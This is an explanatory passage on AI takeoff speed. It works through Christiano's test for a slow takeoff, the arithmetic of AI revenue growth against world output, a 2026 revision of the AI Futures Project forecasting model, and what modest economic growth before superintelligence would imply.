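Steady exponential growth in AI revenue can have little effect on world output at first and then a sudden, large one, as the table of revenue growth illustrates. Christiano put the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff at AI output that triples every year. If AI revenue kept growing 3.2-fold a year, the rest of the economy grew by 3 percent a year, and nothing else changed, world output would just double in the four years before its first one-year doubling began. If AI revenue grew 4.7-fold a year, world output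 would grow by only about 53 percent in the four years before that one-year doubling, and at eightfold by about 31 percent. Growth at the 2025 rate would therefore lead to a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though it would barely show in world output statistics for 2026 and 2027.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives two reasons the takeoff could take longer. Extra labour can achieve only so much without new computers and large training runs, and AI's current growth depends partly on a rapid rise in investment, which is hard to sustain once companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. If AI's growth slowed for that reason before AI became a large part of the economy, the takeoff could still be slow.

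Research progress could also start slowly and then speed up. In November, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed the AI Futures Project's model to include judgement that is hard to train, such as telling whether a better test score means a better model. It assumes this judgement improves only a sixth as fast as the rest of AI's research taste. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if all research taste improves at the same rate. The delay is only 20 months because faster progress elsewhere feeds back into the research. Its length depends on ronbodkin's guess at how slowly this judgement improves, and if some part of the work never improved, the fast final stage in the model would not happen.

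Modest economic growth can even be evidence for a fast takeoff. Christiano argued in 2018 that somewhat weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time very powerful AI arrived. He now thinks there is perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027 unless developers slow down. If it did, the IMF's forecasts imply that world output would have grown by only about 10 percent in three years. So little impact beforehand would be much closer to what Yudkowsky described. Output could still meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff later, if factories, regulation and physical experiments held back growth enough that the economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in one.
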